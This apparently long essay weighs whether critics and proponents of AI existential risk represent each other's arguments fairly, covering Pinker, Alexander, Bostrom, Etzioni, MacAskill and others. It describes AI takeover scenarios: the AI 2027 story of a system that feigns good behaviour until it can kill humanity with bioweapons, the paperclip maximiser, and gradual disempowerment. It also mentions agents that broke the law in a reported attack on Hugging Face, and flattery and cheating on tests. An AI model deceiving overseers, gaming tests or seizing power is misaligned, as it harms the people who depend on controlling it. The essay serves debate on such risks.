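Pinker repeats the objection in his 2026 letter. He writes that doomer scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals through dull and smart humans to AI, and then to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Proponents treat the ideas of a single quantity and omniscience very differently, so it helps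 to consider them separately.

On the first point, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will surpass human beings. He says his argument requires "nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this". He offers this in defence of premise 1, that people will build systems more capable than any human, but the other three premises need their own support.

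Premise 1 doesn't require a single scale. Suppose, for example, that we score a person and two machines out of ten on three tasks.

| | Proving theorems | Persuading people | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Machine A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Machine B | 9 | 9 | 3 |

Machine A is better than the person at everything, so we can call it more capable without deciding how to combine the scores. Whether machine B is more capable than the person depends on how much weight we give to planning, and there may be no correct weight. Pinker's objection is a good one against anyone who confidently ranks machine B above the person. But Bostrom defined superintelligence as outperforming the best human brains in practically every field, which makes it like machine A.

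Alexander makes the same point with a 2017 spoof paper, in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues argued that machines could never be larger than humans. They correctly observed that size isn't one quantity. A snake is long but not tall, and a bubble has a large surface but contains hardly any matter. But this doesn't prevent a machine such as a cruise ship from being larger than a person.

The spoof doesn't cover all of Pinker's objection. A ship doesn't have to be short in order to be long, but a mechanism that suits one problem may be a bad design for another. If abilities traded off like this, engineers might build any number of machines like B and never get one like A. Whether abilities do trade off is a factual question, and the evidence so far favours Alexander. He points out that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often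 without special training in those skills.

He also cites a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that one common factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test, whether of grammar, trivia or programming. If you know how good a model is overall, you can predict fairly well how it will do on a test you haven't seen. The finding describes existing systems, most of which improved because developers made them larger and trained them on more data. It can't guarantee that the next model will improve at skills that no test measures.

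However, Alexander does believe in something very like the single quantity Pinker describes. He mentions research that finds a general factor of ability in rats and in comparisons between species, and suggests this factor may depend on little more than the number of neurons. He thinks AI's intelligence may depend on model size and training data in much the same way, and that a single law might eventually cover both animals and AI. Pinker's ladder from animals to humans to AI is a fair description of this idea. But Alexander calls it his "speculative philosophical research program" and tells Pinker he needn't accept it.

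So the attribution is correct, and it matches Alexander's view almost exactly. But the objection fails because his case for premise 1 doesn't depend on the idea of a single quantity, and would stand even if that idea were refuted. If Pinker presents the objection as a refutation of the case for AI risk, he claims too much, even though he describes one of his targets accurately.

A better version of the objection would challenge Alexander's extrapolation. He accepts that today's systems are better than people at many things and worse at others. He expects continued improvement to carry them past us even at the things they do relatively badly, and sees no compelling reason to expect a ceiling just below human level. That is a reasonable bet for abilities that are already improving quickly. But a skill that improves slowly might take a long time to reach human level, and AI can progress without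 every skill continuing to improve. Still, an AI system wouldn't need to beat us at everything to be dangerous, just as people can control dogs despite having a far worse sense of smell.

Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* publishes an email discussion that followed his article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Diminishing returns give critics another argument, one that assumes intelligence is a quantity, because returns to intelligence can diminish only if it makes sense to speak of having more of it. If each further gain in intelligence brought less power than the last, a machine could be far cleverer than us and only slightly better at achieving its goals. This would be an objection to premise 4, that misaligned systems could overpower humanity, and proponents couldn't answer it by saying that GPT-9 will be cleverer than GPT-6.

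### Has Pinker always expected AI to stop improving?

Alexander supports his reply with an account of Pinker's past predictions, starting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. He says that at each new version of GPT, Pinker seems to have thought it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist sceptical of language models, noticed that they couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after somebody put down two and then added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would fix such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem, and a later OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

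Alexander's summary is less accurate about 2023. Pinker noted that year that AI systems couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, in a line Alexander quotes, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". That leaves room for AI to improve by the same amount every year, which would contradict Alexander's summary.

The exaggeration doesn't make Alexander's argument a straw man, because the point still holds when stated more carefully. Pinker did underestimate how capable language models would become. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the September letter, says he concedes this and adds that he hadn't expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. It is fair to give less weight to the predictions of someone who has been wrong in the same direction several times, but that person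 can still raise a good objection. Pinker's doubts about extrapolation have to be answered with evidence about AI, and much of Alexander's letter provides it.

### Does superintelligence mean omniscience?

The second half of Pinker's description, "perfect omniscience", is much less accurate than the first. Neither Bostrom's definition nor Grace's lower threshold requires a machine to know everything, and Alexander speaks only of exceeding human intelligence.

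Even the most lurid passage that Pinker quotes in his November essay describes a machine with limited powers. The passage comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. An AI called Consensus-1 kills most of humanity with biological weapons, but some people in bunkers and submarines survive the first attack. The AI has to send drones after them, which an omnipotent machine would not need to do.

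Pinker's objection also depends on the exaggeration. He says that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment, which refutes the idea of a mind that knows everything by thinking hard. But the real claim is that a machine could greatly outperform human scientists while learning from experiments as they do. His objection shows only that such a machine would sometimes have to wait for experimental results.

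Suppose a team of biologists spends two years of a ten-year project thinking and the other eight growing cells and watching what happens to them. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster would do the thinking in less than a day. It would still need eight years to run the same experiments in the same order, though it could shorten that time by choosing better experiments or running many at once.

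This is a serious problem for the fast version of premise 4, in which an AI system invents decisive technology before anyone can react. Anybody who expects a machine to do that by thought alone needs to answer Pinker's objection. The objection does little to weaken the slow version, since a machine that gathers influence over years has plenty of time for experiments. The charge of omniscience is therefore a straw man when aimed at superintelligence in general, but not when aimed at some stories about sudden takeover, although "omniscience" is still the wrong word for what those stories assume.

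### Is the paperclip scenario preposterous?

In the September letter, Pinker stands by his claim that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous". His first example is the paperclip maximiser that uses our bodies as raw material. He reports the detail about our bodies accurately, as Yudkowsky's line about our atoms shows.

What Pinker means by "preposterous" matters more. If he means that nobody will ever build a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, proponents can agree, because they never offered the story as a forecast. But if he means that such a machine couldn't exist, he is disagreeing with the orthogonality thesis, and calling it preposterous isn't an argument against it.

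IT之家 reports that one of Pinker's reasons in the letter is that scenarios of this kind confuse intelligence with a desire for dominance. The paperclip machine has no such desire. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, gives the usual explanation that proponents tell the story to show that a machine could destroy us without having anything "against" us. Because the story is meant to exclude malice, it is a strange example of people assuming malice. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* had made this complaint in 2022. One of them, a great admirer of Pinker's books, was surprised that he had debated the subject for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. On this point, Pinker's objection clearly does not match the argument, and it fails once we describe the story correctly.

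In an explanatory note of its own, the Chinese report adds that the paperclip story also assumes an AI system that frantically pursues a single goal. This is a better complaint. People have many goals at once and so, in a loose sense, do current language models, whose answers are meant to be useful, polite and truthful at the same time. Perhaps real systems will never be so single-minded.

But the general argument doesn't require a machine to have only one goal. A machine with three goals, such as making paperclips, making staples and compiling an accurate catalogue of beetles, would have to divide its resources among them, but none of the three would give it a reason to leave us any. A goal that protects people would help, provided it carried enough weight against the others. Premise 3 concerns whether training will reliably produce such a goal. Objecting to single-mindedness therefore doesn't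 refute the argument, but proponents do have to explain why a system with many goals would lack one that protects people.

Singal considers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face a low-stakes example of what the paperclip story describes, because the agents pursued their task single-mindedly and broke the law along the way. The comparison makes the behaviour in the story look less absurd, but it is much weaker evidence about the outcome, since breaking into a website falls far short of overpowering humanity.

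Pinker's claim is therefore harmless if he is rejecting a prediction, but a straw man if he is refuting an argument. In the letter, he seems to be doing at least some of the latter. He lists the maximiser first among the "doomer scenarios", beside others that people do put forward as predictions, and part of his reply to people who think the risk is real is that the scenarios are absurd.

### *AI 2027* as a target

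Pinker chose a better target in his November essay, which opens by quoting the end of *AI 2027* word for word. The AI Futures Project published this scenario, which Alexander co-wrote, in April 2025. In the quoted ending, the AI Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then decides that the remaining people are in its way and releases a dozen biological weapons.

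Pinker attributes the argument fairly. He quotes the text, names a man who helped to write it and tells readers that it comes from the "race" ending, which signals that the story could go differently. He also had good reason to want a definite text. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett and two co-authors complain that critics have "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the people who worry about AI. A critic who answers a vague argument may be told that he has answered the wrong one, which is harder to say when he quotes a text.

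Pinker is right that *AI 2027* is "not just a thought experiment". Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story in their book isn't a prediction, but *AI 2027* is a forecast that named a most likely year, so critics aren't misreading it when they treat it as a prediction.

It is still a mistake to treat the scenario as the argument. A scenario adds many details that the argument doesn't need, and each one makes the whole story less probable. The reader from earlier gives the four premises together a chance of about 41 percent. Suppose the story adds ten details, such as the kind of weapon and the order of events, and the reader gives each a 70 percent chance if everything before it has happened. The complete story then has a chance of a little over 1 percent. This reader could agree with a critic that the story is very unlikely and still give the premises a 41 percent chance.

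Pinker risks blurring this difference when he describes how seriously Alexander takes the forecast. He reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Those figures cover extinction by AI by any means. Any sensible estimate for the specific scenario of factories on icecaps and a chemical trigger would be far lower.

Pinker also gets the timing wrong, or at least invites readers to. Directly after Alexander's estimates of extinction, he writes that Alexander has given no dates, but that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the authors' most likely year. A reader will probably conclude that the authors expected humanity to die in 2027. But the passage at the top of Pinker's own essay dates the attack to the middle of 2030, so the year in the title must refer to something earlier in the story. Humanity's survival past 2027 would not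 refute the prediction Pinker quoted.

He does add that the authors' median dates were "somewhat longer", meaning later. This qualification matters because the most likely year for an event can still be quite unlikely. If somebody gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and no other year more than 15 percent, 2027 is the most likely year even though they think the event will probably happen at some other time. The median is the date by which they think the event has an even chance of having happened, so it better indicates when they expect it.

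Whether Pinker's use of the scenario is a straw man depends on which objection he attaches to it. A joke about the Dow Jones index passing one million, another detail of the story, affects only the story. Other objections would apply to almost any version of the argument. For example, according to Robbins (2026) in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in which Rand awards points to both men, Pinker regards AI's reliance on chips and electricity that people produce as insurance against an apocalypse.

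That challenges premise 4 in general, because every AI system needs hardware and power. An AI that killed the people who kept the power stations running would soon lose power itself. The proponents can answer with the details of the scenario, in which Consensus-1 builds its factories and solar panels first and kills people only when it can manage without them. Until then, it behaves so well that alignment seems to be solved. Robbins reports that Alexander expects people to hand over the power to machines. Pinker could reply that people wouldn't be so careless, and the two would then have a real disagreement, with neither misrepresenting the other.

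Robbins also quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, an episode of his podcast from four days after the essay, Michael Shermer (2026) introduced Pinker and asked where such "precise-sounding" estimates come from. It is a fair question, although one in five and one in three are hardly precise, and the gap between them suggests that Alexander doesn't think they are. Pinker's phrase would be a straw man only if it implied that Alexander had claimed to calculate the risk as an insurer calculates the risk of fire. It is reasonable as a complaint that nobody knows how to derive such a number, but that complaint counts equally against a confident estimate of nearly zero.

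### What has Pinker said about the people?

In September, Alexander was angry mostly about what he saw as Pinker's insults to proponents. In one post he told Pinker that he had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". In another he wrote that Pinker's main contributions to the "mass discourse" had been to say, or to boost other people saying, that proponents fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, that they are paranoid, and that people should laugh them out of the room. Pinker was puzzled by the accusation. This time Pinker says that his opponent has misdescribed him, and the same conditions apply to his complaint.

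The remark about men has some basis. Pinker has written that stories of AI disaster project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and he gives a reason to think this is a mistake. Alexander turns this criticism of the stories into a claim about why people are afraid, and adds the word "only". The two claims are related, because a person might well project male psychology onto machines because he is male. But someone could accept Pinker's claim and still think that many proponents, of either sex, have other reasons for their fear.

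Pinker's defence is that he has criticised claims about existential risk, and that attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person. But he has also criticised the community concerned with existential threats from AI. In a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he writes that it "shares a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruism movements. He says these movements "jumped the shark" when they moved from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with computers that host uploaded minds. The post's author broadly agrees with him but calls him harsh.

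Pinker is criticizing a group of people here, but he also objects to how they reason. He says they start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another. That objection resembles the arithmetic of the four premises, where each uncertain step lowers the probability of the conclusion, and proponents should answer it. The remark about membership adds nothing to the objection, because the clubs people belong to don't affect the strength of their reasoning.

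Pinker's reply also changes the accusation slightly. He says that he has never criticised Alexander, let alone called him names like "paranoid". But Alexander had complained about what Pinker called "us", meaning the movement. Pinker could have insulted the movement without criticising Alexander personally, so his denial and Alexander's complaint could both be true.

Alexander's claim about Pinker's *main* contributions is harder to defend. Pinker discussed AI risk in his popular book *Enlightenment Now* and debated language models at length with Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. "Mass discourse" might exclude the blog debate, but it can hardly exclude the book. Alexander's own open letter quotes Pinker's arguments about AI from several different years. Pinker's September letter also contains much more than criticism of proponents. IT之家 reports that he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly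 constrained AI agents seriously, and that he recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight, legal accountability and human control.

The rest of Alexander's list depends on the phrase "or to boost". It is fair to hold someone who recommends an article without reservation to its main point, but probably not to every aside in it. If an article's main point was that the public should ignore proponents because of how they live, sharing it approvingly was an attack on the people, and Alexander is right to object. If the remark about lifestyles was one sentence in a long article about something else, Alexander has treated Pinker much as a critic treats a movement when he quotes its least careful member. To decide, a reader would have to check each post for which words were Pinker's own and what he said about the others when he shared them.

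## Whose version of an argument must be answered?

A critic who quotes accurately still has to decide whom to quote. People who warn about AI disagree about how and when a catastrophe would happen and how likely it is, so an objection that refutes one person's argument may not apply to another's. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni ran into this problem in 2016.

### A survey about timing

Etzioni, who then headed the Allen Institute for AI, complained about press coverage of the long-term risks of AI and put much of the blame on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He objected that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers' opinions, and then reported a survey of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, sent an anonymous form to 193 of its fellows for him. In its one question, he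 quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41 percent) replied.

| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

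The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anybody about a threat, whereas Bostrom had. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or catastrophic. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's figures would equally support the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

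They also complained that Etzioni had ignored Bostrom's main reasoning. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent machine might do enormous harm, and that people should start preparing well in advance. He wrote that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a breakthrough was near, and he suspected that the researchers he surveyed had underestimated the chance of human-level AI arriving late. Other proponents had said much the same in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but that making such AI safe would probably take several decades of research.

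"It's more than 25 years away" is a good answer to somebody who says superintelligence is about to arrive. To answer Bostrom, Etzioni also needed to show that preparing for it could wait. Perhaps it could, if most safety research done in 2016 would be obsolete by the time anyone needed it. But the survey provided no evidence about that, and its longest category lumped together people who expected superintelligence in 2045 and people who expected it in 2500. Etzioni's survey was therefore a reasonable correction to excited newspaper stories, but his headline turned it into an attack on a straw man of Bostrom's argument.

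In a published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the survey as unique data and said all of them agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

The same objection would apply to more of its targets today. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" that many people in AI safety now share. They expect AI systems to automate most AI research within a few years, superintelligence to follow quickly, and the world to change radically soon after. Showing that superintelligence is still 25 years away would refute their view, but not Bostrom's book.

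### Different routes to losing control

Proponents also differ about what the catastrophe would look like. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture "decisive", because in it an abrupt, large-scale event kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Her main example is Bostrom. Yudkowsky and Soares's book also fits this picture, although the takeover needn't follow a sudden leap in ability. Rob Bensinger points out that the AI in the book's disaster story gets stuck at around human level.

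Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which a series of smaller harms weakens institutions and public trust until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. People usually discuss these harms as part of AI ethics, and they include manipulation, mass surveillance, insecure data and lost jobs. She thinks this account could reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about harms that AI is already causing, since those harms might lead to extinction.

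In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe another route. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and you have money to spend because somebody wants your work. On this view, the economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending. Labour receives about 60 percent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments also need people, partly as taxpayers. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers no longer receive most of the income, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. People might be rich for a while and still have less and less say over what happens.

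The standard argument's third premise is that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours, but Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could lose control even if each system did what its designers intended. The best objection therefore depends on how humanity is supposed to lose control.

| Route | What goes wrong | An objection that would damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | A misaligned system seizes power | AI systems won't have long-term goals of their own |
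| Accumulating damage | Many smaller harms leave society too fragile to survive a shock | Institutions recover between one harm and the next |
| Gradual disempowerment | The economy and the state stop needing people | Voters and governments will notice and intervene in time |

Jedlička (2026) gives an example of the kind of argument needed to criticise the slower routes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group consider feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that would slow them down. People who expect AI to take their jobs might organise, strike or elect governments that restrict it, well before it is good enough to replace them. This seems a serious problem for a process that needs the public to acquiesce for decades, though it would matter much less to a takeover that nobody saw coming.

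Jedlička slightly overstates what the two papers leave out when he says they show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. People may not, they suggest, because companies that profit from replacing workers would use the money to influence voters and politicians. That shows how resistance might fail, but Jedlička can fairly ask why it usually would.

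Estimates of the risk vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, while LeCun considers it effectively zero. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares, Scott Alexander guesses that MIRI is at 95 to 99 percent and that most people in AI safety are around 5, 15 or 30 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited in a book review that Currier reposted on a blog, the median probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 percent, and 9 percent among those who had thought a lot about the question.

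### Three ways to choose

A critic could answer the most influential version of the argument, the most widely held one or the strongest one. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu chose the most influential. They treated Yudkowsky as the central figure among people who worry about AI, and his book with Soares as the closest thing to a canonical statement.

Influence is a good reason to answer a version of an argument if the critic is worried about what the public or politicians will believe. The philosopher Will MacAskill once tried to persuade somebody to give money to AI safety. This person took the risk very seriously and was rich enough to double all philanthropic spending on it, but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's Time article was largely responsible for that impression.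 To change this person's mind, he would have had to discuss Yudkowsky's version, whether or not many researchers shared it.

Many critics of long-term AI risk don't attack a straw man. But a critic who wants to say what people in AI safety believe should start from the views they share, and a bestseller is a poor guide to those. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but they disagree about whether everyone would die. Yudkowsky and Soares also propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Mainstream safety organisations think this policy would be impossible to implement and would wreck the global economy.

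But many people may hold the same view without sharing an argument for it. The 5 percent median summarizes the guesses of 2,778 people, who may have had very different reasons. A critic who concludes that there is no good case for worrying about AI has to look for the best case, even if only a few people make it.

It isn't always obvious which case is best, since the two sides tend to disagree about that too. A useful guide is that more modest claims are easier to defend. Showing that the risk is below 1 percent refutes everyone who puts it at 10 or 99 percent, whereas showing only that it is below 99 percent refutes hardly anyone except Yampolskiy. A critic who wants to dismiss the whole subject should therefore answer the most modest claim that would still justify concern.

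Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are mostly careful about this, and their verdict on the book's "extreme thesis" applies only to the book. But they begin by saying that they want to answer critics who think their work will destroy the world, and they end by suggesting that the most plausible risks are ones with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating on tests. Rebutting one book can't establish that suggestion. Their best argument for it is one that other proponents also need to answer, including someone who puts the risk at 10 percent. They expect a long intermediate stage in which AI systems would be like Microsoft, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and they think people could find and fix problems during that stage.

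### What survives when near-certainty fails

Yudkowsky and Soares say of their title, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes this line and fairly objects that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The review is less accurate when it adds that Yudkowsky and Soares think research will *inevitably* produce superintelligent machines. They want governments to ban such research, and a ban would be pointless if nobody could stop it.

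A philosophy blogger who writes under the name Bentham's Bulldog criticises the book more precisely in *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger lists five ways in which humanity might escape and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have failed:

1. Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10 percent).
2. Ordinary training turns out to be enough to make them safe (70 percent).
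3. Researchers find better methods that work (70 percent).
4. An AI system does something alarming before it is strong enough to win, and people shut it down (60 percent).
5. The system tries to defeat humanity and can't (20 percent).

Disaster requires all five escapes to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 percent. For that probability to reach 95 percent, each escape would need about a 99 percent chance of failing. Near-certainty is therefore easy to refute, because a critic only has to show that a single escape has an even chance of working.

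A 10 percent risk is much harder to get rid of. If one escape has an even chance of working and each of the others fails two times in three, the probability of disaster is still about 10 percent. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't deny this, and adds a chance of about 8 percent that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. The blogger compares 2.6 percent to the risk of being in a car driven by a ten-year-old, and encourages readers to work on AI safety.

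Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objects that this misunderstands the book. He says it argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of it. He thinks a non-expert would be making a mistake to become as pessimistic as its authors after reading one short book. Harms is right that a claim can be true even if a book doesn't prove it. But Bentham's Bulldog also gives reasons to think the claim is probably false, and anyone who accepts those reasons can't also accept the book's title. Harms's better objection is that the five steps leave out other routes to disaster, including gradual disempowerment. If so, 2.6 percent is an estimate for only one version of the argument, and the total risk should be higher.

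MacAskill had criticised the book too, and Bensinger replied that even MacAskill's optimistic assumptions seemed to leave at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill, who himself puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 percent, answered that this "isn't what I was arguing against". Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, agreed that weaker claims matter more for deciding what to do, but he thought it reasonable for a reviewer to respond to the much stronger claim that the book emphasises. This seems right, provided nobody then quotes the reviewer as having shown that the weaker claims are false.

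### When proponents choose the target

In the same exchange, a proponent attacked a straw man. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger wrote that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". He also thought MacAskill opposed government monitoring of computing power and favoured building superintelligence as fast as possible. MacAskill denied all three and said he wanted "everything and the kitchen sink", including ways to slow AI development at the critical moment.

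Bensinger had said that he might have misunderstood, and MacAskill admitted that he had worded a sentence about regulation badly. But MacAskill's review also said that "the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important", and Shlegeris called Bensinger's summary "a ridiculous straw man". Bensinger explained that he had read MacAskill's line as a polite gesture, partly because he remembered MacAskill's views as much more optimistic. He conceded that he had been overconfident and put a correction at the top of his post.

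He also complained, with some justification, that few people seemed interested in whether MacAskill had misrepresented MIRI. People often describe MIRI as believing that today's safety research is irrelevant to superintelligence, but MIRI actually believes that it is insufficient. MacAskill accepted the correction, which barely weakened his objection, and asked how anyone could be so confident that the research would be insufficient, even with help from advanced AI.

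Alexander is harsher on critics in his review of the book. He describes one reasonable reply to the case for AI risk, that the danger depends on many uncertain steps and might be a century away, but answers that it is hard to get the estimated chance of disaster within a decade below 5 or 10 percent. He says hardly anyone understands probability well enough to make this reply but badly enough to want to, so "everyone else just deploys insane moon epistemology". His examples include people who think one failed prediction discredits all predictions, and people who cite a theorem that supposedly makes intelligence impossible.

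Some people do say such things, and Alexander is entitled to refute them. But his phrase "everyone else" covers too many critics. The gaps Katja Grace finds in the argument don't depend on a theorem or a failed prophecy, and neither do Bentham's Bulldog's five escapes. Alexander has answered some weak critics and drawn a conclusion about all of them, which is a weak man argument. He does go on to imagine a sceptic psychoanalysing him in return, and admits that most of us ignore alarming predictions in much the same way.

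Sorting critics into groups helps only if the groups match the critics' reasons. In *The Three AI Pills*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes four positions by how much people expect AI to be able to do, and considers two of them reasonable. This separates someone who judges AI by an old version of ChatGPT from someone who expects rapid progress, but it has no obvious place for a critic who expects superintelligence and thinks we can make it safe. *VET* (Morris, 2026) separates AI Denial from AI Normalcy, as well as from Hype and Doom, so it doesn't group people who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies with people who say AI doesn't work.

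Critics lump people together too. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) objects to the stereotype that one camp cares about bias and inequality and the other only about extinction, because many people fit neither description and people within each camp disagree. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* attributes a single science-fiction scenario to "doomer circles", then objects that AI might save humanity from asteroids, pandemics and famine. Bostrom made a similar point in 2003, as a reason to build superintelligence soon.

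### Is LeCun representative?

Proponents who spend a lot of time answering LeCun can say they didn't seek out an easy opponent. He is one of the most distinguished AI researchers alive, and many people believe him. If proponents worry that his views will shape policy, he is an excellent person to answer.

LeCun's estimate of effectively zero, however, is well below the median in the survey of researchers, which makes him an outlier, as Yampolskiy is at the other end. A proponent who refutes LeCun's confidence has shown that the risk isn't negligible but hasn't refuted Aaronson's position. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson gave a probability of about 2 percent that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

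Aaronson also names a target. He rejects Yudkowsky's scenario, which he calls "Orthodox", and in particular its practical use of the orthogonality thesis. He accepts that a brilliant machine could care only about paperclips, but thinks that knowledge tends to improve people's goals, so separating knowledge from good goals would take some effort. He does misstate the proponents' view when he complains of being asked to fear an alien "solely because it's alien and because it's so smart", since they fear it because of what it might want.

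### AI as a normal technology

A proponent who wants to show that sceptics have no good case needs to answer more systematic work than LeCun's. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that AI systems could improve themselves at an accelerating rate. He argues, among other things, that good ideas get harder to find and that one bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and he replies to Bostrom by name. His objection applies to the fast version of the fourth premise and doesn't rule out a slow loss of control.

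The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will change society over decades. They don't mean it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

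Their argument depends on separating three stages: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people to adopt them. Different things limit the speed of each stage. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a good sign of sepsis but doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed it yet. Mistakes like this make people cautious. Even where safety isn't an issue, habits and organisations change slowly. Factories needed nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

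Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 study that found 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are now old, and AI tools that work for hours unsupervised may spread differently. But their general argument doesn't depend on the study. They say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so a proponent can't answer it just by pointing to the latest model.

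Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast a median outcome and say they aren't certain of it. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10 percent chance could agree with them about the median, since that risk lies in unusually bad outcomes. The disagreement over policy is sharper. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, so they would rather make society more resilient.

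Slow adoption does not reassure Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence as AI gradually spreads. They do disagree about control with Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies with strict human supervision will lose out to companies without it. Evidence about what companies do could help settle this.

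Some proponents have answered the essay properly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's theses, including that AI will be adopted slowly and that superintelligence is a confused idea. Members of the group also debated both of the essay's authors, and the two sides then published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025). According to an abstract, this statement accepts that alignment remains unsolved and recommends not letting AI run critical systems by itself.

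*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that events have already overtaken some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. It also concedes that the essay is probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

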